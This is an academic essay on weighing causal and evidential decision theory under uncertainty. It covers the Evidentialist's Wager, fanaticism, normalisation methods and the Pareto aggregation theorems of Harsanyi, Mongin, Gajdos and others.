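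The theorem is less useful for two parties than for one unsure agent, because applying it to each party separately leaves each with its own arbitrary unit. It therefore cannot show that a dose matters as much to one party as to the other. The committee has to base a common unit on its members' shared aim of saving lives.

A causal decision theorist can also accept this unit and still give no weight to evidential value measured in it. The best reply appeals to the ordinary choices in which the two theories agree. Anyone who discounts evidential value only in Newcomb's problem would have to explain why its weight relative to causal value changes there.

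### The Evidentialist's Wager

So far, the stakes in Moral Newcomb have been 8.8 doses under EDT and one dose under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues think the EDT figure is usually far too low, because the universe is probably very big and many other people, now or in the future, may reason much as the agent does and face similar choices. Her one-boxing is evidence that they one-box too and find their boxes full. Her choice doesn't affect theirs, so the stakes under CDT stay the same.

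Suppose that n agents, including her, face Moral Newcomb and always choose alike. The evidential stakes are then 8.8n doses, and the causal stakes are still one dose. If her credence in EDT is c, the weighted sum favours one-boxing when c × 8.8n > 1 − c, which simplifies to c > 1/(8.8n + 1).

| Agents who choose alike (n) | Evidential stakes, in doses | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
|---|---|---|
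| 1 | 8.8 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 88 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 880 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 8,800 | 0.011% |

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that someone with only 1% credence in EDT should one-box if her doing so raises the probability of one-boxing by one percentage point for each of about 1,025 other agents. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives. It is much harder to estimate how many of these people would face such problems and how closely their choices would match hers.

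"The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that an altruistic agent who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct should typically act as EDT recommends, even if she is much more confident in CDT. According to the paper, the same holds for FDT, which also takes account of non-causal correlations.

Altruism is essential here because an agent who wanted the medicine only for herself would gain nothing from full boxes elsewhere, so her evidential stakes would stay at 8.8 doses. The committee is altruistic, but it may owe its efforts only to its own patients. If so, both parties should leave the other agents out of the calculation, however many there are.

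Some agents may also be *anti-correlated* with the committee, tending to two-box when it one-boxes. If they outnumber the correlated agents, EDT itself recommends two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues think correlated agents are probably more common, since people have no reason to think they are unusual, and that an exact balance between the two kinds would be a striking coincidence. But the Wager can fail without an exact balance. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that there are a thousand more correlated agents than anti-correlated ones and that there are a thousand fewer. Her choice then gives her no evidence, on balance, about how many boxes elsewhere are full, and the threshold returns to 10.2%. The Wager therefore depends on the argument that she is probably typical.

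An infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of the agent, which seems to strengthen the Wager but also makes it harder to state. The copies obtain infinitely many doses whether they all one-box or all two-box, so simply counting doses leaves EDT indifferent between the two acts. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use a rule called Expected Catching Up. It compares two acts within larger and larger regions centred on the agent, and ranks one act higher if its expected value is greater in every region beyond a certain size. If correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in all the large regions, the evidential stakes grow without limit while the causal stakes stay at one dose. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for one-boxing, whatever the exchange rate between the theories, as long as it is finite.

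A serious problem with this rule is that moving people so that those saved by anti-correlated agents live nearest can reverse its verdict, even though everyone is as well off as before. Ignoring location seems better, but the philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that doing so, together with some other plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds impossible to rank against each other. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

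### Whether the scale stacks the deck

A scale may seem unfair if one theory nearly always wins on it. MacAskill and colleagues consider total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which values the average. One could put them on a common scale by assuming that they assign the same value to any world with only one person. In a world of eight billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare would then be worth eight billion times as much under total utilitarianism as under average utilitarianism. The average theory would have almost no influence, however plausible the agent found it.

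Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that the bias can also favor average utilitarianism, which determines almost every choice if one assumes instead that the theories agree about worlds with 10^100 people.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that the analogy fails. When the population theories agree about the one-person world, the stakes are never higher under average utilitarianism, but on the shared scale for decision theories, they can be higher under CDT. In their example, Evil Twin, an agent is choosing for a charity, with $10,000 in the open box and either $20,000 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor is 99% reliable. The agent's evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always makes the same choice, and gives the proceeds to an "anti-charity" that cancels the charity's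 work dollar for dollar.

| | Without the twin | With the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value of one-boxing | $19,800 | $9,900 |
| Evidential value of two-boxing | $10,200 | $5,100 |
| Evidential stakes | $9,600 | $4,800 |
| Causal stakes | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Credence in EDT needed to one-box | 51% | 68% |

The Evil Twin case shows that correlations can reduce the evidential stakes, so the scale does not favour EDT in every case. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because an agent whose choice is correlated with one other person's is probably correlated with many people's. In practice, the evidential party would still win most contested decisions. This imbalance comes from the parties' beliefs about the universe, not from the unit of value. That is a fair defence against the charge that the scale is rigged, but it does not make the result more attractive to the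 causal party.

If the committee uses equal weights and has no correlated counterparts, the evidential party wins case X (Moral Newcomb) by 8.8 to 1, and the causal party wins case Y, where the open box holds nine doses, by 9 to 0.8. With twelve or more perfectly correlated committees, the evidential party wins both. The causal party calculates that it would then do five doses better if the committee tossed a coin in each case, so it has no self-interested reason to accept the sum. It would change its mind only if it had some doubt about CDT, though with a hundred correlated committees, 0.2% credence in EDT would be enough for it to one-box in case X.

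### Fanaticism

A decision rule is *fanatical* if astronomical stakes can determine what it recommends, however unlikely they are. Yudkowsky feared that the weighted sum has this problem. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives an example involving moral theories. An agent is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory on which one option is worth 10 and another is worth 5. She has 0.001% confidence in a theory on which the first is worth 5 and the second 1,000,000. The expected values are about 10 and 15, so by the weighted sum she ought to choose the second option, although she is almost certain that it is worse.

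The Wager is not always fanatical in this sense. If an agent has 5% credence in EDT, one-boxing is the better option once there are just three perfectly correlated agents, including her. The worry applies to people who have almost no credence in EDT but think there are millions of correlated agents, and to anyone who accepts the infinite version.

One way to avoid needing a common scale is to give EDT no credence. The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* argues that a single clear failure would justify this. It proposes XOR Blackmail, in which an honest predictor sends someone a letter demanding money only if either her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. EDT recommends paying because that would be evidence that the house has no termites, even though paying has no effect on whether it does. A commenter replies that this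 test may be too strict for any decision theory to pass.

Another way out is to cap value. Baker considers a function that levels off near 100, which prevents the million-unit theory from dominating. But this also hides large differences that ought to count. If one theory has 100,000 units at stake and another has 10,000, both figures become roughly 100, so an agent who is 51% confident in the second theory follows it. She may also doubt whether the cap is correct. Far more is at stake under the uncapped rule, so weighing the two rules by their stakes favours the fanatical answer again. Baker notes the similarity to the Wager.

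The causal party cannot simply object that fanaticism is absurd, because its own theory also maximises expected value. The forum post *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* points out that almost any plausible view about what is valuable can lead to fanatical verdicts when combined with expected value. Someone who would give up a guaranteed dose for a one-in-a-million chance of ten million doses already accepts that small probabilities can settle a choice. She needs a separate reason to make an exception for the small probability that a decision theory is correct.

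### Giving each theory an equal spread

The alternative is to rescale the theories so that each has the same overall influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this aim the *principle of equal say* and compare several ways of achieving it. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. Variance normalisation, which they favour, equalises the variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean.

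They reject range normalisation because it gives too much power to theories that divide options into two groups. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family only by lying. Range normalisation treats lying under the second theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so she has to tell the truth. Variance normalisation reduces the second theory's influence because so many of its options lie at the extremes.

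The committee has to decide which options to include when it normalises the theories' values. If it normalises within each case separately, differences in stakes disappear. Gustafsson notes that range and variance normalisation are equivalent when there are only two options. Each party then has one unit at stake in every contested case, and equal weights always produce a tie. Normalising across both cases works better. At n = 1, the values of the four joint policies have a standard deviation of 4.4 doses on the evidential theory and 4.5 on the causal theory, so rescaling changes little. With a hundred correlated committees, the evidential standard deviation rises to 442 doses, and rescaling cancels the increase.

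| Rule, with equal weights | Result when n = 1 | Result when n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scale | One-box in X, two-box in Y | One-box in both |
| Equal spread within each case | Tie in both | Tie in both |
| Equal spread across both cases | One-box in X, two-box in Y | One-box in X, two-box in Y |

Equal spread across the cases therefore lets each party win the case that matters more to it, as bargaining did. But the result depends on which cases the committee includes. Suppose n is 1 and the committee adds case Z, where the open box holds one dose and the closed box may hold 100. The evidential stakes in case Z are 97 doses, which raises the evidential standard deviation to 48.7. The 8.8 doses at stake in case X are now 0.18 of a standard deviation, while the causal party's single dose is 0.22. The committee therefore two-boxes in case X, even though case X itself hasn't changed.

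Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose keeping the scale fixed by including every set of options an agent might ever face, weighted by how likely she would have thought she was to face it before she had any evidence. Gustafsson objects that these original probabilities seem irrelevant to what the agent should do now. They would also be hard to work out, and if two parties had different ones, they would first have to agree on whose to use.

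Equalising the theories separately in each decision avoids these difficulties but has worse ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any such method can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A. Gustafsson shows that, like My Favourite Option, it can also lead to a plan that is worse than another available plan under every theory. In one version of his case, an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn something that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between an option worth 4 under both theories and an option worth 5 under the theory that gained support but 1 under the other. Normalisation leads her to follow the more credible theory each time. Under either theory, that plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option is worth 4.

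Baker objects to the principle of giving rival theories equal say. Suppose someone is torn between Peter Singer's view that affluent people must give up a great deal to help those in need and Dudeism, a philosophy of taking it easy based on the film *The Big Lebowski*. Most people would think more is at stake if Singer is right, but giving the two views equal say removes that difference.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a similar objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. On the committee, each theory represents people who have to live with the decision, so the objection supports giving the theories equal say. But fairness doesn't determine which method to use. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes work with the same three researchers, reports that the project in a certain sense failed to find a principled way to normalise theories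 one at a time. It adds that any method that respects unanimous preferences and gives no single theory complete control is vulnerable to lying.

### Disagreement about risk and about values

The argument for a shared value function works less well when the parties disagree about risk. Suppose a committee is choosing between 64 doses for certain and a fair coin toss that yields 144 doses or none. A risk-neutral party values the toss at 72 doses and prefers it by 8. A cautious party prefers the certain doses, but the size of its preference depends on how we represent its caution.

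The cautious party may follow ordinary expected utility theory, with utility equal to the square root of the number of doses. The certain doses are then worth 8 units and the toss is worth half of 12, or 6, so it has 2 units at stake. To compare these units with doses, one could assume that the parties agree about the value of one dose or about the value of 144 doses. The second assumption multiplies the cautious party's units by 12.

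Alternatively, it may value doses as the other party does but follow risk-weighted utility theory. If it squares the probability of doing better, it values the toss at a quarter of 144, or 36 doses.

| How we represent the cautious party | Its stakes | Risk-neutral party's stakes | Choice with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, agreement about one dose | 2 | 8 | Coin toss |
| Square-root utility, agreement about 144 doses | 24 | 8 | 64 doses |
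| Risk-weighted utility, value measured in doses | 28 | 8 | 64 doses |

The party makes the same choice in all three rows. The risk-weighted version has a natural scale, because both parties can agree on the value of outcomes that are certain. With square-root utility, they disagree even about how much better 144 certain doses are than 64, and the result changes with the point at which they are assumed to agree.

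Parties with different values face the same difficulty. Suppose the causal party wants to save as many years of life as possible, while the evidential party still counts lives. They could assume that they place the same value on saving an adult with ten years left, or on saving a child with seventy. The causal party's stakes are seven times as large on the first assumption as on the second. Philosophers have proposed looking for a comparison or source of value that the theories share, but this case has at least two candidates, and the parties have no reason, based on their values, to choose one over the other.

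### Carr's alternative

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories. In the version that Carr (2021) summarises in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, an agent assigns probabilities directly to hypotheses about how valuable each option really is:

Expected value of A = the sum, over all possible values v, of P(the true value of A is v) × v

In Moral Newcomb, an agent might think there is a 20% chance that one-boxing is better by the equivalent of 8.8 lives and an 80% chance that two-boxing is better by the equivalent of one life. One-boxing is then better in expectation by 0.2 × 8.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.96 lives. She doesn't need to work out how the two theories compare, because she measures the difference between the options in lives from the start.

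Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that an agent still needs some justification for using one unit. He imagines Inti, whose own intuitions conflict about whether eating a fish is wrong. She values avoiding the fish at −1 in either case. She values eating it at 1 if animal suffering is negligible, and at −6 if animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. She gives each hypothesis equal credence, so eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5, which is worse than −1, and she should avoid it. The comparison is legitimate because she built both hypotheses herself and kept the unit the same. Another character, Extani*, takes one set of values from Peter Singer and another from the philosopher W. D. Ross. He has no reason to think that their units match, and calling them hypotheses about value instead of theories does not give him one.

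Aboodi thinks the second situation is typical when doubt comes from experts or from disagreement among peers, as it does in the committee. Its members can use a life as their common unit, but this again relies on their shared value function. They would also need joint probabilities for the hypotheses, but each party is certain of its own hypothesis. Carr's approach is more promising for one person with mixed intuitions about Newcomb's problem than for two parties.

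Carr also suggests representing values by ranges when a theory does not supply exact figures, and the exchange rate could be treated the same way. Suppose the committee can agree only that an evidential dose is worth between one fifth of a causal dose and five causal doses. With equal weights and n = 1, the evidential stakes in case X are between 1.8 and 44 causal doses, always more than the causal stakes of 1. In case Y they are between 0.16 and 4, always less than the causal stakes of 9. The committee can therefore one-box in X and two-box in Y without a more exact rate. If there are twenty correlated committees, the range for case Y is 3.2 to 80, which extends both below and above 9, so the committee would need a more exact rate to decide.

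### What would settle the question

For a single agent with fixed values who is unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT, the shared value function is the best available scale for comparing the two. To reject it, she would need a reason to discount evidential expected value, and that reason couldn't already assume CDT. If she accepts it, the Wager depends on how many agents are correlated with her, how far her altruism extends and whether she can tolerate fanaticism. Evidence could help her estimate only the number of correlated agents.

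The committee also has to decide what the scale is for. If it is meant to measure the strength of each side's reasons, a party certain of CDT will put the evidential reasons at zero whatever the unit. If it is meant to share control fairly, giving each theory equal spread across a list of cases is easier to defend, provided that the parties agree on the list before they know which version would favour them. If the parties' values also differ, they would have to negotiate an exchange rate, because neither party's values determine one.

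## Whether one rule can respect what every party prefers

Whatever scale the parties use, they would expect a joint rule to rank one option above another whenever every party prefers the first. Economists call this requirement the *Pareto principle*. A stronger version also covers ties. The rule must rank two options equally if every party is indifferent between them, and must rank the first higher if some parties prefer it and the rest are indifferent. The principle conflicts with other plausible requirements once the parties differ in more than their values, even though it seems very weak.

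### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used the Pareto principle to argue for a weighted sum. He assumed that each member of a group follows expected utility theory, that the group's joint preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If the joint preferences also satisfy the Pareto principle, they must take this form:

Joint value of A = w₁ × (first party's expected value of A) + w₂ × (second party's expected value of A)

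Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the result with an example about fruit. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Under one plan, a fair coin gives both of them the fruit they want on heads and coconuts on tails. Under another, Ann gets her apple on heads, Bob gets his strawberry on tails, and the loser of the toss gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they want under either plan, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle the plans are equally good. Expected utility averages the values of the heads and tails outcomes, so the value of satisfying both people plus the value of satisfying neither must equal the value of satisfying only Ann plus the value of satisfying only Bob. If satisfying neither has a value of zero, the value of satisfying both is the sum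 of the values of satisfying each alone.

This gives parties a reason to accept a weighted sum even if none of them doubts its own theory. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and the sum leaves out fairness. With equal weights, giving a dose to one party's patient for certain is just as good as tossing a coin between two patients, though many people would think the toss fairer. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, traces this kind of objection to Peter Diamond in 1967.

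### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi assumed shared probabilities, and the theorem fails without them. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a result he proved in 1995. Suppose the parties differ in both beliefs and values, and the joint rule must itself maximise expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one set of values. Under the weaker Pareto principle, the rule has to take either its probabilities or its values from a single party. Under the stronger version, no such rule exists. (Both results need some technical conditions, which ensure that the parties' disagreements are wide enough.)

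*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two men who agree to fight a duel, though either could back down. In this version, which changes the paper's numbers slightly, each man values winning at 1, losing at −4 and not fighting at 0, and is 90% sure that he will win.

| Outcome | First man's value | Second man's value | Sum |
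|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Second man wins | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each duellist expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, so both want to fight. But if they agreed on the probability of each outcome, their expected values would add up to −3, whatever that probability was. A joint rule that uses one shared probability and adds their values with equal weights must therefore rank the duel below not fighting, while the Pareto principle requires it to rank the duel above.

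Unequal weights can solve the problem in this one case. If the first man's values count ten times as much as the second's, his victory is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and his defeat is worth −39. A joint rule that gave him a 90% chance of winning would then favour the duel. But the rule fails on other bets with the same weights. Suppose prize C is worth 1 to the first man and nothing to the second, while prize D is worth nothing to the first and 10 to the second. With weights of ten to one, both prizes are worth 10 to the group. Suppose also that a bet pays C if the first man would have won the duel and D if he would have lost. Each man thinks he has a 90% chance of getting the prize he wants, so both prefer this bet to the reverse one. The joint rule ranks the two bets equally, whatever probabilities it uses, because the prizes are worth the same to the group. The same construction works for any pair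 of positive weights if the range of prizes is wide enough.

Even a small disagreement about probabilities is enough. If one party thinks rain is 60% likely and another thinks it is 55% likely, they can bet on whether it will rain and a second, independent event will also happen. If both give the second event an 87% chance, the first party thinks the two events are about 52% likely to happen together and the second party thinks about 48%, so they again disagree about which side of the bet is more likely to win.

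Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In his main example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor country with old crafts and traditional farming and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love it and expect the bridge to bring only a few conveniences. Everyone wants the bridge, but if they agreed about its effects, they would disagree about building it. Mongin thinks the organisation should give their agreement no weight, because their reasons conflict and so provide no case for or against the bridge.

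One could reply that a country is entitled to a bridge all its people want, whatever their reasons. Mongin accepts that unanimous political decisions can have this authority, but he attributes it to democratic sovereignty, not to the Pareto principle. Similarly, the members of a committee may be entitled to act on a unanimous vote because they run the hospital, even if an outsider could learn little from the vote about what would be best for them.

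### Parties who respond differently to uncertainty

So far, each party has assigned an exact probability to everything. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, study parties that may not. For example, a party might consider a range of probabilities and value each option at its lowest expected value in that range, which is a form of maxmin. In their setting, everyone knows the probabilities in a lottery, but nobody is given the probabilities of the states of the world. An option specifies which lottery the group faces in each state.

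A party is *neutral towards uncertainty* if it never gains by mixing: when it is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between either of them and a lottery over the two. To measure departures from neutrality, take a good outcome worth 1 to the party and a bad outcome worth 0. One bet gives the good outcome if some event E happens and the bad outcome if not, and the opposite bet reverses them. Then let:

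k = (value of the bet on E) + (value of the bet against E) − 1

A party that gives E a 60% chance values the bets at 0.6 and 0.4, so k is zero. A maxmin party that considers every probability from 20% to 80% values each bet at 0.2, so k is −0.6.

The theorem of Gajdos and colleagues has three conditions, somewhat simplified here:

- The preferences of each party, and those of the joint rule, rank all options consistently and without sudden jumps.
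- All of them apply expected utility to a set of "regular" options, usually those whose results do not depend on the state. Mixing in a regular option cannot reverse a preference between two bets, and a preference about what happens if E occurs does not reverse when the result in the other case changes.
- For each party, there are two regular options between which it alone has a preference.

Under these conditions, a joint rule satisfies the Pareto principle only if it is a weighted sum and every party that shares the weight is neutral towards uncertainty (k = 0). A party that is not neutral therefore gets either all the weight, making it a dictator, or none. This is true even if all the parties consider the same range of probabilities.

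The proof first shows, much as Harsanyi did, that the joint rule has to be a weighted sum. The second step uses bets on outcomes that matter to only one party. The joint rule has to treat these bets as that party does, so its k must equal the party's. Every party with some weight therefore has the same k. The last step uses a bet between two outcomes that two parties rank in opposite ways but the joint rule values equally. Because the joint rule values them equally, the formula gives zero for this bet. Neither party values them equally, though, and since both have the same k, their departures from neutrality add up rather than cancel. The weighted sum can then be zero only if k is zero.

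An example adapted from one by Gajdos and colleagues illustrates the clash. A sealed shipment contains ten doses, which suit either children or adults, and nobody has any idea which. One party cares only about the children's ward and the other only about the adults' ward. Both follow maxmin and consider every probability from 0 to 1 that the doses suit children. The supplier offers to replace the shipment with a lottery that has a 10% chance of yielding ten children's doses, a 10% chance of ten adults' doses, and an 80% chance of nothing.

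| Option | Children's party | Adults' party | Joint value, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Adults' doses | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Lottery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sealed shipment | 0 | 0 | 0 as a weighted sum, 5 by its contents |

Both parties prefer the lottery, because each fears that the shipment contains nothing it can use. But the group would value the contents at 5 whatever they turned out to be. If the joint rule follows the parties' preference, the group must give up a shipment worth 5 for a lottery worth 1. If the weights are unequal but both positive, a lottery with smaller chances creates the same problem.

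Zuber extends the impossibility to a wider class of preferences. He assumes only that each party, and the group, ranks all options consistently, uses expected utility when probabilities are known, and respects *monotonicity*. Monotonicity means that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better in any state. If the parties' values are diverse enough and the stronger Pareto principle holds, all the parties must maximise expected utility and share the same probabilities. Either different beliefs or a departure from expected utility is therefore enough to rule out a joint rule of this kind.

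### What the escapes give up

Most writers respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the joint rule then uses one weighted combination of the parties' values and another of their probabilities. With equal weights, the joint rule gives each dueller an even chance of winning and opposes the duel. Gilboa and colleagues worry that, without this change, a ruling party might cite the impossibility theorems as an excuse for ignoring minorities. The drawback is that the joint rule can now overrule a unanimous group.

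Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, instead count a unanimous preference only if some single belief, held by everyone, would make the option better for each of them. The duel fails this test because it is better for the first man only if his chance of winning is above 80%, and for the second only if that chance is below 20%. An exchange in which each side prefers what the other has can pass. They treat the two cases differently because incompatible beliefs mean that someone is wrong, which is not true of different tastes.

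Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin imagines two people who each secretly draw a ball from an urn and then replace it. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is only a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would have to have drawn one too. If both report that an even number is unlikely, an observer can infer that each has drawn a white ball, so the number is certainly even. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call such cases "complementary ignorance", and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) explains that they are a problem for the restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's reports, so it is less worrying for a committee whose members talk to each other.

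Restricting the principle to shared beliefs also fails when parties are not neutral towards uncertainty. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, give the example of a country that could build an expensive defence to protect its fisheries from predators that thrive in warmer water. The technology industry wants to build it for the business. The defence lowers the catch if the sea warms by less than three degrees, but saves the fish if it warms by more. Suppose both industries think warming could be from two to four degrees, and both follow maxmin. The fishing industry then wants the defence as insurance against the worst case. If a neighbouring country promised the fishing industry access to cooler waters, the industry would no longer want the defence, although its beliefs about the climate would not have changed. Danan and colleagues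 call this *spurious hedging*.

One proposal is to count a party's preference only if it holds under every probability the party takes seriously. The joint rule can then give weight to several parties only if there is at least one set of probabilities that all of them take seriously. This limit disappears if the rule has to respect shared preferences only where the parties also assign the same values to the possible outcomes. The rule can then use probabilities anywhere between theirs, but agreement between parties with different values counts for much less.

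A more radical way to weaken the principle is to apply it only to final outcomes, never to uncertain prospects. The group would then respect what people want but not necessarily what they believe. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that it is hard to tell outcomes from prospects. A refreshing swim with friends sounds like an outcome, but its value depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of getting cramp depends on the chance of drowning. Broome suggests treating complete descriptions of how the world might turn out as outcomes, but people rarely have preferences about anything so detailed. For the hospital committee, saving a life is probably close enough to a final outcome.

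#### Changing what the joint rule must be like

The parties could instead keep the Pareto principle and weaken the requirements on the joint rule. Gajdos and colleagues show that a weighted sum works if the rule can violate the part of their second condition that keeps preferences within one state independent of what happens in the others. The group can then no longer reason state by state. In the shipment example, it would trade the sealed box for the lottery, then want the box back as soon as anyone read the label, whatever was written on it.

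Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, also keep the Pareto principle and drop the requirement that the group maximise expected utility. They use range normalisation, setting each party's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. The joint rule calculates a weighted sum for each set of weights on an approved list and uses the lowest result, which protects whichever party does badly. In the duel, winning becomes 1, losing becomes 0 and not fighting becomes 0.8. Each man expects 0.9 from fighting, so every set of weights favours the duel. But if the only approved weights are equal, the group values either man's victory at 0.5. It then prefers the duel even though it considers both possible results worse than not fighting.

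Another option is to let the joint value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. Zuber reports that Mongin found such a rule for parties that maximise expected utility with different beliefs. In the duel, adding up the men's own expected values gives the first man's interests nine times the weight of the second's in the state where the first wins, and the reverse in the state where the second wins. Critch's machine, which favours the player whose beliefs better predicted its observations, works in a similar way. The joint rule endorses the duel because it gives each man's death the least weight in the state where he dies. State-dependent values also don't help parties that are not neutral towards uncertainty, since the theorem of Gajdos and colleagues already allows such values.

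#### Leaving some options unranked

The joint rule might also decline to compare some options. In the simplest model, one option counts as at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every set of probabilities on a list. Nakamura (2026) reports in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that earlier work showed that if all the parties and the joint rule have preferences of this kind, the joint rule must ignore at least one party's preferences unless some set of probabilities appears on every party's list.

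Nakamura shows that the difficulty is worse when plausibility comes in degrees. In his model, a party lets an option fall short under a probability by up to a certain margin, which is larger for less plausible probabilities. If the parties' values are diverse enough, the Pareto principle forces the group to ignore at least one party unless they all find the same probabilities *most* plausible. For example, if one of two parties finds a 50% chance of rain most plausible and the other finds 51% most plausible, a joint rule of this kind has to disregard one of them, even if both take everything from 30% to 70% fairly seriously.

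A similar problem can arise when parties withhold judgment. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider a counterpart to the Pareto principle: if no party is prepared to call X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't be either. In their example, Ann and Bob are comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both think the first state has a probability between 20% and 80%. At 80%, Ann expects 10 from the reform, and at 20%, so does Bob, so neither is prepared to call the status quo at least as good. But the average of their values for the reform is −20 in both states, so a joint rule with equal weights has to rank the status quo above it.

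Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this principle, the group can take account of several parties' values only if those parties assign the same exact probability to each state. Otherwise, only one party's values count, even if everyone considers the same range of probabilities. Like Danan and colleagues, they avoid this result by applying the principle only where the parties value the outcomes in the same way. For every combination of probabilities that the parties take seriously, the group must then consider at least one weighted average of them. If Ann takes 60% seriously and Bob takes 30% seriously, the group must consider at least one probability from 30% to 60%.

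Unranked options are a particular problem for the committee because it must still act even if it can't compare one-boxing with two-boxing.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems apply directly to some of the committee's possible disputes about risk. The risk-neutral party and the cautious party with square-root utility both want only to save lives, but they count as having different values here. The cautious party is indifferent between 36 certain doses and a fair coin toss for 144 or none, while the risk-neutral party prefers the toss. The risk-neutral party is indifferent between 72 certain doses and the same toss, while the cautious party prefers the certain doses. If they also disagree about probabilities, they face the problem that Mongin identified.

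Gajdos and colleagues show that parties with the same attitude to known risks can use a weighted sum even if they respond differently to unknown probabilities. Suppose a shipment contains either 60 doses or none. One party puts the chance of a full shipment at 50% and values the shipment at 30 doses. The other considers every probability from 20% to 80%, follows maxmin, and values it at 12. With equal weights, the joint value is 21. This rule respects every unanimous preference, and it does not conflict with monotonicity because the parties rank the possible contents the same way.

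These theorems are harder to apply to a party that uses risk-weighted utility. Such a party departs from expected utility even for the toss of a fair coin, whereas Zuber's theorem and the usual applications of the theorem by Gajdos and colleagues assume expected utility for known probabilities. Gajdos and colleagues cite a result by Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin, proved in a somewhat different framework, that joint rules are essentially impossible for rank-dependent theories, the family that includes risk-weighted utility.

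#### Causal and evidential parties

All these theorems attach probabilities to states of the world, and an option does not change the probability of a state. CDT and EDT disagree about exactly this. In Moral Newcomb, the states could be that the closed box is full or empty, or that the predictor is right or wrong. With p again standing for the causal party's probability that the box is full, the parties use these probabilities:

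| State | EDT, if one-boxing | EDT, if two-boxing | CDT, if one-boxing | CDT, if two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closed box is full | 99% | 1% | p | p |
| The predictor is right | 99% | 99% | p | 1 − p |

The first description suits only the causal party, whose probability is the same for both options, and the second suits only the evidential party unless p is one half. In that case, the causal party chooses as if it thought the predictor was right half the time, so the dispute has the same form as a disagreement about facts, but it can't be recast this way in general.

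Broome comes closest to covering evidential agents. He uses the version of expected utility theory that Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed, which values options by the evidential formula. He proves Harsanyi's theorem for a group whose members all use this theory, but only under stringent assumptions. He also shows that their joint preferences can satisfy the stronger Pareto principle only if all members agree on the probability of every event. Groups whose members are all evidential therefore face much the same obstacle as groups whose members all follow Savage's theory, which Broome classes as causal. No published theorem appears to cover a group with both kinds of members.

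When the parties have the same values, as in the committee, a weighted sum of causal and evidential value satisfies the Pareto principle, because it ranks one option above another whenever both parties do. Taking this sum also amounts to averaging the parties' probabilities. With equal weights and p at one half, the committee gives the closed box a 74.5% chance of being full if it one-boxes and a 25.5% chance if it two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 7.45 doses and two-boxing 3.55. The committee chooses as an evidential party would if it thought the predictor was 74.5% reliable.

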